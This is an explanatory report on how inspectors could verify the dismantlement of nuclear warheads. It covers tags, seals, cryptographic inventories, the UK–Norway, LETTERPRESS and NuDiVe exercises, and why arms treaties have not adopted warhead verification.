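The table follows an American warhead through the stages that the Nuclear Threat Initiative described. Much of the detail on dismantlement comes from *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), in which British Pugwash, a scientists' group that works on arms control, reviewed Britain's research.

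| Stage | How a host could cheat | Where inspectors check identity |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on a missile or aircraft | Mount a fake for inspectors to find | On removal, when the warhead or its container gets a tag |
| Storage at a military base | Swap the warhead, or present it twice | On arrival, on departure and after moves within the base |
| Transport to the dismantlement plant | Switch containers on the way | At both ends of the journey |
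| Storage at the plant | Open the container and replace the contents | During storage and on removal |
| Dismantlement | Keep some plutonium, or bring in a substitute | Before the warhead enters the room, and on the containers that leave |
| Storage of the parts | Return the parts to weapons use | During storage and on removal |
| Disposal | Hand over other material | On arrival at the disposal plant |

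Inspectors do not check the warhead while it is on the road. The Nuclear Threat Initiative advised against it because routes and schedules are among the host's most sensitive operational secrets. During the journey, inspectors have to rely on the tag and seal.

Dismantlement is harder, because inspectors can't watch it and the object that went in no longer exists afterwards. In the British plan, inspectors search the room and leave before dismantlement starts. Only one weapon enters at a time. Portal monitors, which are detectors at the doorways, check for nuclear material going in or out. The parts leave in several closed containers. Inspectors put a new tag on each container and record its link to the weapon's tag, then search the empty room again. The work can take months, and the parts may wait years for disposal.

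The inspectors therefore infer that the parts came from the warhead because nothing else could have got in. Comparing the mass of plutonium before and after would strengthen the inference, but Anderson and colleagues reported that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had not worked out how to do this. Taking the weapon apart changes its shape and shielding, which affects the radiation readings. Gamma-ray measurements gave only a lower limit on the mass, and neutron measurements gave only an upper limit.

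The Department of Energy's 1997 study suggested a more direct way to link dismantled parts to a warhead. Inspectors would irradiate the warhead with neutrons just before dismantlement, which would split some of its nuclei and leave a mixture of radioactive isotopes. These decay at different rates, so their proportions in the parts would later show how long ago the irradiation took place. If the result matched the recorded time, the parts almost certainly came from that warhead. According to Anderson and colleagues, this was the only radiation technique clearly specific to an individual weapon, but it needed further research.

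### Tags that are hard to copy

A tag identifies an object. A printed serial number is enough if nobody has a reason to forge it, but a state can easily copy one onto a fake warhead. More secure tags use random patterns that even their makers could not reproduce.

Sandia's reflective particle tag is a patch of clear adhesive containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral. When an inspector lights the tag from different angles, the flakes reflect different patterns (Gonzales 2010). The inspector photographs these patterns and compares them with new photographs at the next visit. To copy the tag, a forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of thousands of microscopic flakes. The device that reads the tag has to attach to a frame around it, so Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues worked on one that does not need to touch the tag.

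An object's own surface can also identify it. DeVolpi, of Argonne National Laboratory, described examining a weld or joint with an electron microscope, or making a cheap plastic cast of it, much like taking a fingerprint. Another method uses ultrasound to map random features just below the surface. A host cannot transfer these features to another object, but wear and weather can change a surface.

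A host can defeat a tag by copying it, moving it to another object without leaving traces, or altering the reader to accept a false tag. Altering the reader raises the same equipment authentication problem as an information barrier. A simple reader helps. British researchers found that people comparing photographs by eye did better than a computer, which could be confused by changes in lighting.

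The United States developed and tested tags for START I to mark the first stages of Soviet missiles. Fuller (2006), in *US START TID Development Program*, recalls that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory secretly defeated Sandia's first reflective tag around 1988. The Department of Energy then had one laboratory develop each design and another attack it. After six years and $30 million, an improved reflective tag and an ultrasonic one had passed this testing. But the treaty relied instead on serial numbers that the host supplied and attached. Fuller, who managed part of the programme, did not know why, but thought the tags might have been too complicated or intrusive, or the decision might have been political. Much of the work became secret, especially the successful attacks, so outsiders can't judge how secure the two tags were.

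### What an intact seal proves

A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container but, unlike a lock, is not meant to keep anyone out. Nuclear Engineering International describes the coin-sized metal seal that IAEA inspectors use to close a loop of wire. They enclose the ends of the wire in a metal cup, whose copper cap snaps shut and cannot be reused.

An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened that closure since the inspector sealed it. It doesn't show that the container held a warhead when it was sealed, or that nobody cut through the back. The host might also have replaced the whole seal, so the seal needs its own tag. A broken seal could be a sign of cheating or of an accident, such as a forklift hitting the container.

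British researchers tried to protect the rest of the container by embedding optical fibres in its walls. Cutting through a wall would probably change the light passing along the fibres, even if someone repaired the hole. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes a newer Sandia prototype with a material that turns brown when someone tampers with it.

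Published attacks suggest that ordinary seals are easy to defeat. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seal designs at Los Alamos, most of them widely used by industry and the US government. They defeated every one with simple tools, reaching the contents without leaving evidence that the seal's normal inspection would detect. Their 132 successful attacks took a practised person 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from 3 seconds to about two hours. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the attack, so price was a poor guide to security.

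A state would have far more time than that during years of storage in its own building. But most of these seals were commercial products, and the study doesn't show how well a seal designed for warheads would hold up. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) noted that few existing seals seemed to have been designed for disarmament and that better ones were possible. Johnston and Garcia also thought that small changes would make most of the seals much harder to defeat, as would teaching inspectors which attacks to look for.

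Inspectors can make cheating harder by combining seals with cameras, motion sensors and radiation detectors, because a host then has to defeat several devices at once. This works best at a storage site for retired warheads, where inspectors may only need to confirm that nothing has moved. At a busy base, the same equipment would reveal much more. The INF Treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of missile plants, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned that monitoring warheads this way could expose the movements of weapons and their guards.

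### Why hosts resist tags on live weapons

A warhead contains high explosive and a detonation system, so its owner worries about anything that could expose it to heat, static electricity or radio energy. The United States requires a formal safety study before staff can use new equipment around a nuclear explosive. When the Pantex plant considered more than 150 commercial devices for its own identification project, only a radio tag called RuBee met its safety and security rules. Approving and introducing the tag took about five years, even though no foreign government had to agree to it.

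Tags can also reveal where weapons go, and checking them interrupts work. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, points out in the foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) that the United States would have to accept at its own bases every measure it wanted at Russian ones.

One option is to tag and seal the container instead of the warhead. This avoids most of the safety problems, but it works only if the container stays shut, and the host may need to open it for maintenance. Alternatively, the host's staff could attach a tag to the warhead while the inspector watches.

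Sandia proposed a more unusual solution in the early 1990s, the "buddy tag", which never touches the weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived the idea for warheads. The host receives one tag for each warhead it declares and keeps the right number of tags at each site. An inspection would work like this:

1. The inspector names a site at short notice, and traffic in and out stops.
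2. The host switches on the tags there. Each contains a motion sensor that should detect a move of more than a metre.
3. The inspectors arrive a day or two later, check that the tags are genuine and confirm that none has moved.
4. They count the warheads without touching them. If there are more warheads than tags, the host has broken the treaty.

With tags, inspectors don't have to count every warhead in the country at once. Suppose a treaty allows 1,000 warheads and the host keeps 1,050 at ten declared sites. At least one site must have fewer tags than warheads. If the host concentrates the shortage at one site, a random inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding it, and ten independent inspections have a 65 percent chance. Because any tag can be used for any warhead, the host doesn't reveal which weapon has moved where.

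DeLand and colleagues built a prototype and acknowledged several weaknesses. Someone has to watch the perimeter after step 1, or the host could drive the surplus warheads away before the inspectors arrive. Warheads are much easier to smuggle out than the missiles Sandia had designed the original tag for. The host could also hide a real warhead elsewhere and leave a mock-up beside its tag, so inspectors would still need seals or occasional radiation measurements. If the host keeps the 50 extra warheads at an eleventh, undeclared site, the tags won't reveal them. But that site would need its own guards, transport and maintenance, which foreign intelligence might notice.

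### Committing to an inventory without revealing it

The two sides also need a list of the warheads, which the host may not want to hand over. It can use a cryptographic commitment instead, as with a secret template. The host hashes each warhead's record together with a long secret random number and gives the inspector only the hash. The random number prevents the inspector from working out the record by guessing. To open the commitment later, the host reveals the record and the random number, and the inspector recalculates the hash to check that it matches.

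A host can commit to a list of its weapons and their locations without revealing it, then open the records that inspectors choose. Richard Garwin proposed this in 1990 for declaring conventional forces in Europe, and the National Research Council suggested it in 2005 for whole warhead stockpiles. The host could reveal more of the list as trust grew, and inspectors could challenge selected records in the meantime. Suppose the host has committed to the locations of 1,000 warheads and 50 of the locations are false. If inspectors choose 60 records at random, have the host open them and visit those locations, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. The host can't correct a record after learning that inspectors have chosen it.

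A single declaration soon goes out of date because warheads move. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, designed a "Warhead Passport" that records each warhead's history as a chain of commitments. An entry has 11 fields, including the time, location, status, operation and staff responsible. The host adds one whenever it moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead:

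1. It combines each field with a secret random value and hashes the result.
2. It hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash is the commitment.
3. It produces a succinct zero-knowledge proof (a zk-SNARK), a very short proof that the change from the previous entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, a journey must take a plausible time, and dismantlement must happen at an agreed site.
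4. It sends the commitment and the proof to the other side, which checks the proof and stores the commitment.

Each new entry includes the previous commitment, so the host cannot rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. The other side can't normally tell which commitments belong to the same warhead.

In a challenge, the other side picks a commitment and asks for particular fields. The host reveals those fields and enough neighbouring hashes to recalculate the final hash, while the other fields stay hidden. An answer can still reveal more than the other side requested. If Russia learns that an entry records maintenance at Pantex and sees the link to the previous entry, it can infer that the warhead was already at Pantex, because maintenance does not move a warhead.

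The system also allows for accidents. If a blizzard delays a Russian train by a day, the journey exceeds the time limit and Russia can't produce the usual proof. Russia then marks the entry as an exception and reveals the reason, and the United States either accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission.

The United States and Russia distrust each other's hash functions, so the system hashes each record with both an American function and a Russian one. To alter a record unnoticed, a host would have to break both. Secrecy is less well protected, because being able to work backwards from either hash would be enough to expose the data.

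Perry and Zhukov measured these averages on rented cloud computers:

| Step | Time | Size of result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a commitment | 0.16 seconds | 79 bytes |
| Prepare the data for the rule-following proof | 4 minutes 25 seconds | |
| Generate that proof | 32 minutes 50 seconds | 384 bytes |
| Check it | 0.02 seconds | |
| Prove that a revealed field belongs to a commitment | 0.59 seconds | 346 bytes |
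| Check that | 0.08 seconds | |

Checking the proofs takes little computing, and thirty years of records would take up about 22 gigabytes, even with 10,000 updates a day. Producing the proofs is much slower. At 37 minutes each, 10,000 proofs a day would keep about 260 such computers running around the clock. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would greatly reduce the work, but the two governments would have to trust a function that isn't one of their own standards.

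All of this proves only that the records are consistent with one another and follow the rules, not that they match real objects. A host could keep a flawless passport for an empty container or hide a warhead that has no passport.

Perry and Zhukov argue that the underlying data should be accurate because each country's military relies on its own warhead database. Errors could lead to a lost or stolen weapon, and a false second database would be risky to maintain. This is a good reason to believe that the host knows where its warheads are, but a weaker reason to believe that it has declared them all, since it could leave out fifty and track them on a short separate list.

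Pomper and colleagues therefore combine the passports with sensors on the equipment that handles and transports warheads, and with visits to declared sites. If a sensor recorded a warhead being loaded but no passport showed a move at that time, inspectors would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. A host could avoid such discrepancies by building new warheads in secret and moving them with equipment that carries no sensors, so they also include inspections of suspect sites.

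## Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons

Scientists designed most warhead inspection methods for two nuclear powers checking each other. If many countries joined a disarmament treaty, those without nuclear weapons would also want to know whether the weapons were gone. The Sandia panel noted that a zero-knowledge test convinces only the people who take part in it, and one remedy is to include people from other countries. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that participants in their joint research considered this vital if the world was to accept and trust a verification system.

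If inspectors come from a state without nuclear weapons, a leak during an inspection could put both governments in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I forbids the host to help such states make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those states to receive that help. Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), who worked for two of the organisations in the British–Norwegian project, asked whether an accidental leak counts as assistance and whether information about a weapon's non-nuclear parts does, questions that negotiators would have to settle. They thought that on the strictest reading of the treaty, the risks of using international inspectors would probably be too great.

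Anderson and colleagues report that Britain takes the treaty articles to mean that verification must not reveal any design information to the inspector. The United States and Russia could make verification easier by agreeing to share some secrets with each other, but under this interpretation Britain could not do the same with Norway.

Inspectors from these countries also know less about weapons. The officers in Field Test 34 took a refresher course on American designs and still missed many of the fakes. A Norwegian inspector could not legally receive such training.

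### A barrier that both sides designed

In 2005 Britain offered to work on verification with any interested state that had no nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and about 20 people from the two countries met in London in March 2007 to plan what became the UK–Norway Initiative. Four Norwegian research organisations worked with Britain's defence ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The work was observed by VERTIC, a non-governmental group in London that studies verification. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, no nuclear-weapon state had collaborated in this field with a state without nuclear weapons before.

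The two countries' first project was an information barrier. They agreed on a single design, and each built its own prototype. A germanium detector recorded gamma rays, and a battery-powered electronic unit compared their energies with those expected from the material the host had declared. As with earlier barriers, the inspector saw only a green or red light, and the unit then deleted the data.

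Both sides had several ways to check the device. They had designed it together, and they put both prototypes through an agreed series of tests before using them. The device was built from separate modules made of ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module with another copy, and could then take the removed module away to look for alterations. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

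This partly solves the problem of equipment becoming classified once it has measured a secret object. In the UK–Norway design, only one module has to stay with the host. But that module is the best place for a cheating host to hide a false program, and the inspector can never examine it after it has been used on a warhead.

For safety and secrecy, the researchers tested the prototypes with cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. This made the task easier, because cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays at well-known energies, whereas plutonium emits many weaker ones that a detector has to separate. The device also did not measure mass or distinguish weapons-grade material from other grades, although the team planned to add both. A mass test would need a threshold, which the inspector could set only if the host had declared something about the mass.

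The project ended in 2016, when the team published the device's design documents, computer code and performance data on a website. Anyone can now study the device, which is unusual in a field where many results are secret. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a critical history of the British programme, writes that the researchers regarded the device as a research tool rather than something inspectors could use.

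### Torland and Luvania

For the second project, the researchers rehearsed managed access to a weapons plant, using two fictional countries. Torland had nuclear weapons and wanted to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs. It invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one of them.

Norway played Torland, the state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, the state without them. Because the roles were reversed, the people with real secrets weren't running the weapons plant, and each side could see the problem from the other's position. The plant consisted of mock-up facilities in Norway, laid out from generic elements that any country's weapons complex might have. The bomb was a mock-up with a cobalt-60 source inside. The British team first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and agree on procedures, then returned in June 2009 for the inspection.

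The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. They covered sensitive objects with shrouds. Inspectors could take notes only on numbered pads that the hosts supplied, and the hosts read the notes before releasing them. Only the hosts' equipment could enter the high-security area, and the hosts' staff took every measurement and applied every seal while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers in an office outside that area.

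Dismantlement took several days, and the bomb's core moved to a different sealed container at each stage. The inspectors first had the empty room swept with gamma and neutron detectors. After each stage, the information barrier checked the container declared to hold the core, and ordinary detectors checked that all the other containers held nothing radioactive. If both checks passed, the core could only be in the declared container. The team used the barrier four times and got a green light each time.

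To check that nobody swapped the hosts' seals, the inspectors added a simple version of Sandia's reflective particle tag, made with ordinary glitter, and compared photographs of it in their office.

### What the inspectors could confirm

The British inspectors reported high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin bomb had moved through the dismantlement process as Torland said, but they could not confirm that the original object was an Odin bomb. The hosts had shown a few of them the outer casing and given them censored documents with serial numbers and dates, but a host could forge these. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". The same problem arises in proving that the first warhead in a template comparison is real. The two countries thought that even an improved barrier could show only that an object was consistent with a weapon.

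Several things got in the inspectors' way:

- Some of the tools for dismantling the bomb were under shrouds. The inspectors couldn't seal them, because the hosts needed to use them, and couldn't see whether a shielded container was hidden underneath.
- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and photographing seals in awkward corners was difficult.
- The inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction.
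- Drawings of the building did not show enough detail in three dimensions for the inspectors to plan where to put seals and cameras.

The hosts didn't have enough staff. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also realised that several answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, so they suggested that a host should agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them together.

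Relations between the teams became friendlier as the week went on. The participants thought this could help build trust, but that inspectors should keep some professional distance. The Luvanian team also felt more pressure to deliver what it had agreed because it knew that other countries would study its conclusions. At the end, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security. The two countries had no way to measure confidence and wanted one.

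The exercise by Norway and the United Kingdom showed that the inspectors felt sure, but it did not test whether their confidence was justified, which is a serious gap. Field Test 34 included 32 fakes, so its organisers could count how often inspectors were wrong. Norway and the United Kingdom mention no planned fakes or diversions. They noticed several moments when the hosts could have removed material, but argued that a real host could not have predicted these opportunities and might not have risked using them.

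The exercise also couldn't show whether managed access protects the secrets of a real weapon, because it involved no real secrets. It did show that Britain and Norway could spend years on the subject, design equipment together and stage an inspection without either government concluding that it had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. British and American laboratories could not have shown this by working with each other, since both countries already have nuclear weapons and a 1958 agreement lets them share design information. The British participants also said that the Norwegians challenged their long-held assumptions.

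The Norwegians also learned from the British. In December 2010 the two countries held a more realistic exercise in Britain. Norwegian participants told Plant that this was a turning point, because they came to accept that Britain's concerns about security and proliferation were genuine obstacles to inspection. From 2013 to 2015, the project worked with King's College London on controlled exercises about trust, using facilities attached to a Norwegian research reactor.

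### The parallel work with real weapons

Britain did much more with the United States than with Norway, though the British–Norwegian project attracted the publicity. The British and American governments began cooperating in 2000 but did not disclose it until Barack Obama's second term. Plant concludes from the public record that the two countries tested detectors on Chevaline warheads, a retired British type, as workers took them apart. In 2011 they practised a complete monitored dismantlement at Burghfield, Britain's warhead assembly plant, on a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosive. Norwegian inspectors could not have taken part in most of this work without seeing something that the law forbids Britain to show them.

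Plant judges that the UK–Norway Initiative made little serious technical progress in its first few years and mattered mainly because it existed. He also suspects that the Labour government supported it partly to reassure its own members of parliament about disarmament while preparing to renew Britain's nuclear forces. But he credits the project with making such cooperation seem normal. Though both governments initially faced scrutiny over whether they might breach the treaty, dozens of countries were discussing the same subjects together ten years later.

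Sweden also joined this work, and studied with Britain how to detect explosives and what a dismantlement plant might need. In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. They held their main exercise, LETTERPRESS, over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England that had once stored nuclear weapons.

In LETTERPRESS, the inspectors had to monitor the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, an earlier stage than the one covered by the exercises in Norway. A treaty might require this withdrawal long before anyone agreed to dismantle the warheads. The exercise used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British nuclear bomb, along with realistic handling procedures and the base's old weapons facilities. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*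 (2019) describes it as a role-playing simulation in the field. According to Plant, the United States had never worked with states without nuclear weapons on verification research before.

A senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two weeks of their life. In April 2018 the Quad (2018) told a treaty meeting that it was writing an evaluation report. By October 2019, however, its members had given only general briefings and had not published a detailed account like those Britain and Norway had published of their exercises, so outsiders could not easily judge what participants had learned. The planners had wanted an exercise they could repeat to train more inspectors, but Plant thought the cost made this unlikely.

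### The International Partnership

In December 2014, the United States launched a much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative as its partner. It was founded on the principle that countries with and without nuclear weapons should develop the methods together. By May 2024, its members were 30 countries and the European Union (Switzerland and the United States, 2024, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*). Three of the 30 countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain and France.

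From 2015 to 2017 the members concentrated on the dismantlement of warheads because they considered it the most essential and most difficult part of verifying disarmament. They divided the process into 14 steps, from a warhead's removal from a missile or aircraft to the disposal of its material, and looked for procedures and technologies that inspectors could use at each step. Staley Grant, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts more than 35 reports and papers from this phase.

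They then moved to practical trials. Belgium led a demonstration at its nuclear research centre in Mol, where teams tested many detectors to see how well they could confirm that nuclear material was present or absent. Germany and France organised an exercise called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification). In a third phase, which began in 2020, the members applied the methods to a fictional nuclear-armed state, Ipindovia. One working group considered how to verify a cut from 500 warheads to none, and another how to verify that Ipindovia was staying at 500.

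In their ten-year review, Switzerland and the United States say that the Partnership has identified "a substantial toolkit" of procedures and technologies for verifying limits, reductions and dismantlement, but that more conceptual and technical work remains. Many of the tools came from elsewhere, and the Partnership has not used them on a warhead. But it has given people from 27 countries without nuclear weapons some experience of how an inspection would work, which no pair of weapons laboratories could do.

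### An inspection that failed without any known cheating

*Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) describes the first NuDiVe exercise, held in September 2019 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 exercise* lists participants from 13 countries. The 2019 exercise concentrated on procedures. The organisers repeated it in April 2022 with more advanced equipment and people from 11 countries, and published an unusually frank account, the University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*.

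In the 2022 scenario, Ipindovia had agreed to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. The inspectors came to verify the dismantlement of one warhead, from which the hosts had already removed the explosive. Its core was a californium and barium source that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium, far less than a weapon would contain, but it produced real signals in the detectors.

The organisers assumed that cameras, a portal monitor and many of the seals were still in place from an earlier inspection. This left time to add four technologies:

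| Technology | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Gamma camera | To show any radioactive material hidden in the walls or floor of the dismantlement room |
| TRIS, Sandia's template system | To confirm that the warhead was still the same item, and to record a template of the nuclear material after dismantlement |
| Electronic seal with an optical fibre | To record every opening and closing of the nuclear material's container |
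| Hashing of photographs and video | To show that the hosts had not altered the files before releasing them |

The inspectors used TRIS only to track an item, so they didn't need a trusted reference. They recorded the hashes of the photographs and video first, so the hosts could review the files for secrets before handing them over.

The trouble started on the fourth day, after the simulated dismantlement. The procedures required the teams to seal the container of nuclear material first, in the room where it stood, but the teams agreed to deal with the other containers before it. The hosts then proposed sealing the nuclear material in the equipment room, because they wrongly believed the job required a terminal there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.

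Nobody had searched the equipment room for hidden sources or sealed its possible escape routes. For part of the time, a single inspector among several hosts watched the open container. One of the room's two cameras froze for a few minutes, and the other did not show everything. Then the terminal for the electronic seal failed, and the technical staff brought in a spare that nobody had declared authenticated.

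When the inspectors reviewed the video, they saw a host leaning over the container and could not rule out that this person had taken something out. No one had checked the cart underneath either, where a host might have stuck some of the material. The inspectors also did not want to rely fully on their own colleagues' accounts, since a colleague might have been distracted, coerced or bribed. They concluded that they could not confirm the dismantlement. The hosts were confident that no material had gone missing, but they admitted they were partly to blame and asked for the treaty's commission to examine the incident.

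The University of Hamburg account records other lapses. The inspectors persuaded the hosts to plug an unchecked storage device into the secure terminal. The hosts sent one another WhatsApp messages instead of using the walkie-talkies provided. The checklist and the full procedures gave different limits on how many people could be in the room, which caused repeated arguments. Relations started out friendly, as in Norway, but here they got worse during the week.

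Some of this was bad luck, because several participants were new to verification and the pandemic had kept the teams from meeting beforehand, which they had been able to do in 2019. Trained inspectors would probably have refused to move the container. But the organisers had also deliberately loosened the rules, because the evaluators of the 2019 exercise had recommended more flexibility. The 2022 evaluators wanted the teams to follow procedures strictly, never leave an inspector alone, and have someone on hand who could stop the exercise when things went wrong.

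The outcome shows that an honest host could fail an inspection even if every radiation measurement worked. This is a failure of completeness, which researchers usually discuss in terms of random counting errors. If one dismantlement in a hundred ended this way, Ipindovia's cut of 500 warheads would produce five disputes that further measurements could not easily settle. The cut would also be slow, taking nearly ten years at one warhead a week, though experienced teams could work faster and a plant could have several rooms.

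A test by two friendly laboratories would probably have missed these weaknesses, because their staff know one another and the equipment. The table compares NuDiVe with the earlier exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Object | What the public knows of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway, 2009 | Britain and Norway, with roles reversed | Mock bomb with cobalt-60 | High confidence in the chain of custody, but no proof that the object was a weapon |
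| Burghfield, 2011 | Britain and the United States | Detailed mock-up with real fissile material | An official summary and some technical papers |
| LETTERPRESS, 2017 | Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States | Casings and containers of a retired bomb | General briefings and a short account |
| NuDiVe, 2022 | 11 countries | Source imitating 50 grams of plutonium | Inspectors could not rule out diversion |

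The exercises with the most published detail used the least realistic objects. Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons have practised tracking an item and guarding a room, but none of these exercises tested whether they could recognise a real warhead from behind an information barrier without learning its design. In 2010 Norway and the United Kingdom thought such inspectors could contribute to the chain of custody, but that their role in confirming the first warhead was unclear. Later exercises did not clarify that role.

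### Who takes part now

Russia and China sent observers to the International Partnership's first phase, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but neither joined the second, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023). The May 2024 list of 30 members doesn't include Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. China had at least one separate exchange with Britain, at a Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang in 2014, but Plant found nothing public about what they discussed.

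The absence of Russia and China limits what the Partnership can achieve. Its members can agree among themselves on how to search a room or seal a container, but Russia and China have not accepted any of these procedures and might object to all of them. Since its first phase, the Partnership has had no participants like the Russian specialists who looked for weaknesses in CIVET.

The members planned to finish their third phase in 2025 and begin a fourth in early 2026. In their 2024 paper, Switzerland and the United States did not say what the fourth phase would cover or mention any plan to bring in Russia and China. In April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues were still urging governments to support the Partnership.

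Work is also moving to the United Nations, to which all the nuclear-armed states belong. In 2024 the General Assembly began setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification. Mayhew and colleagues expect the group to start work in 2027. Separately, an expert panel will present six policy memos on disarmament verification in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

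## Why no nuclear treaty has adopted warhead verification

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspectors to take some radiation measurements and even X-ray images of missiles, but in every case the inspectors were checking something easier than whether an object was a warhead.

### What treaties let inspectors measure

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and had a range of 10,500 kilometres, well beyond the treaty's limit. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that some canisters might hide an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* records that the Soviet Union agreed, after considerable discussion, to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons from a canister. Three warheads should emit more neutrons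 than one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without knowing how either warhead worked. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia conference paper, this was the treaty's only check on nuclear components.

The treaty also let 30 Americans live at the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk could still make larger missiles, so each railcar carrying one out had to pass through an American X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed whether the missile was a banned type. X-rays had exposed more secrets than any other method in Field Test 34, but the missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads, so the images could not reveal a warhead's design.

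CargoScan still caused a dispute between the Americans and the Soviets. The Federation of American Scientists dates the agreement on monitoring equipment and procedures to December 1989, two years after the treaty was signed. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviets disagreed and had concerns about its operating parameters. A missile left the plant in March, during the dispute. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, calls this episode a rare low point and describes the treaty's implementation as otherwise successful in both countries.

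START I added rules for counting warheads on missiles without exposing them. When a cover hid the front of a missile, inspectors measured the cover twice and compared the average with figures from an earlier demonstration. The US Department of Defense text allows a difference of up to five percent, presumably so that a larger cover could not conceal extra warheads. To build trust in the neutron detectors, the treaty also required the inspecting side to hand over one of each item, except the calibration source, for the other side to buy or examine before the detectors' first use, according to the US Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*.

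Under New START, inspectors used the same kind of detector to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia had designed the first version in the late 1980s for a different purpose, distinguishing missiles under the INF Treaty, but the measurement stayed the same.

### Why absence is easier to show

To show that an object is not nuclear, an inspector compares its reading with the natural background, which is not secret. If a detector counts 100 neutrons with nothing nearby and 104 beside the object, the difference is well within chance, and the inspector has learned nothing about any weapon. Confirming a warhead, however, requires comparing the reading with what a genuine warhead emits, which the host wants to keep secret.

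The INF measurement fell between the two. If one warhead added 400 counts to the background, three similar ones would add about 1,200. The inspector could set the threshold anywhere near the middle and tolerate large errors. The host disclosed a rough neutron count, which reveals far less than a full gamma-ray spectrum or an image.

A test for absence can still miss a warhead. The host could shield it, and uranium emits so few neutrons that a neutron detector might not detect a weapon without plutonium. Under New START, though, the host would have had to fit both the hidden warhead and its shielding on a working missile, alongside its declared warheads. A storage bunker would have much more room for both.

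### The openings that closed

The best chance for a treaty on warheads came at Helsinki on 21 March 1997, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework for START III. Under the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), each country would reduce its strategic warheads to between 2,000 and 2,500 by the end of 2007. The treaty would include measures to make warhead inventories transparent and to destroy warheads, partly so that neither side could rebuild its forces quickly. According to a 1997 text published by the Federation of American Scientists, no earlier strategic arms treaty had included such measures. Experts would discuss tactical weapons and long-range sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles separately.

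Negotiations were to start only when START II, signed in 1993, entered into force. According to a US official statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, the government was still developing options for warhead transparency and had made no decisions, and the talks were waiting for Russia to ratify START II. Mayhew and colleagues instead blame the delay on ratification in the United States. Under the Helsinki statement, the Russian parliament had to approve START II, and the US Senate then had to consider a longer deadline for carrying it out.

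START II never took effect. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and Russia announced that it would no longer be bound by START II. The two countries also signed SORT that year, which had no verification provisions of its own. The Trilateral Initiative ended the same year without a signed agreement.

New START had narrower aims than the Helsinki framework. It limited deployed strategic warheads and simplified START I's inspections. American officials still wanted to limit warheads directly because Russia had more of the shorter-range ones. Gottemoeller notes in the foreword to the study by Pomper and colleagues that the Senate wrote this aim into American law when it approved New START.

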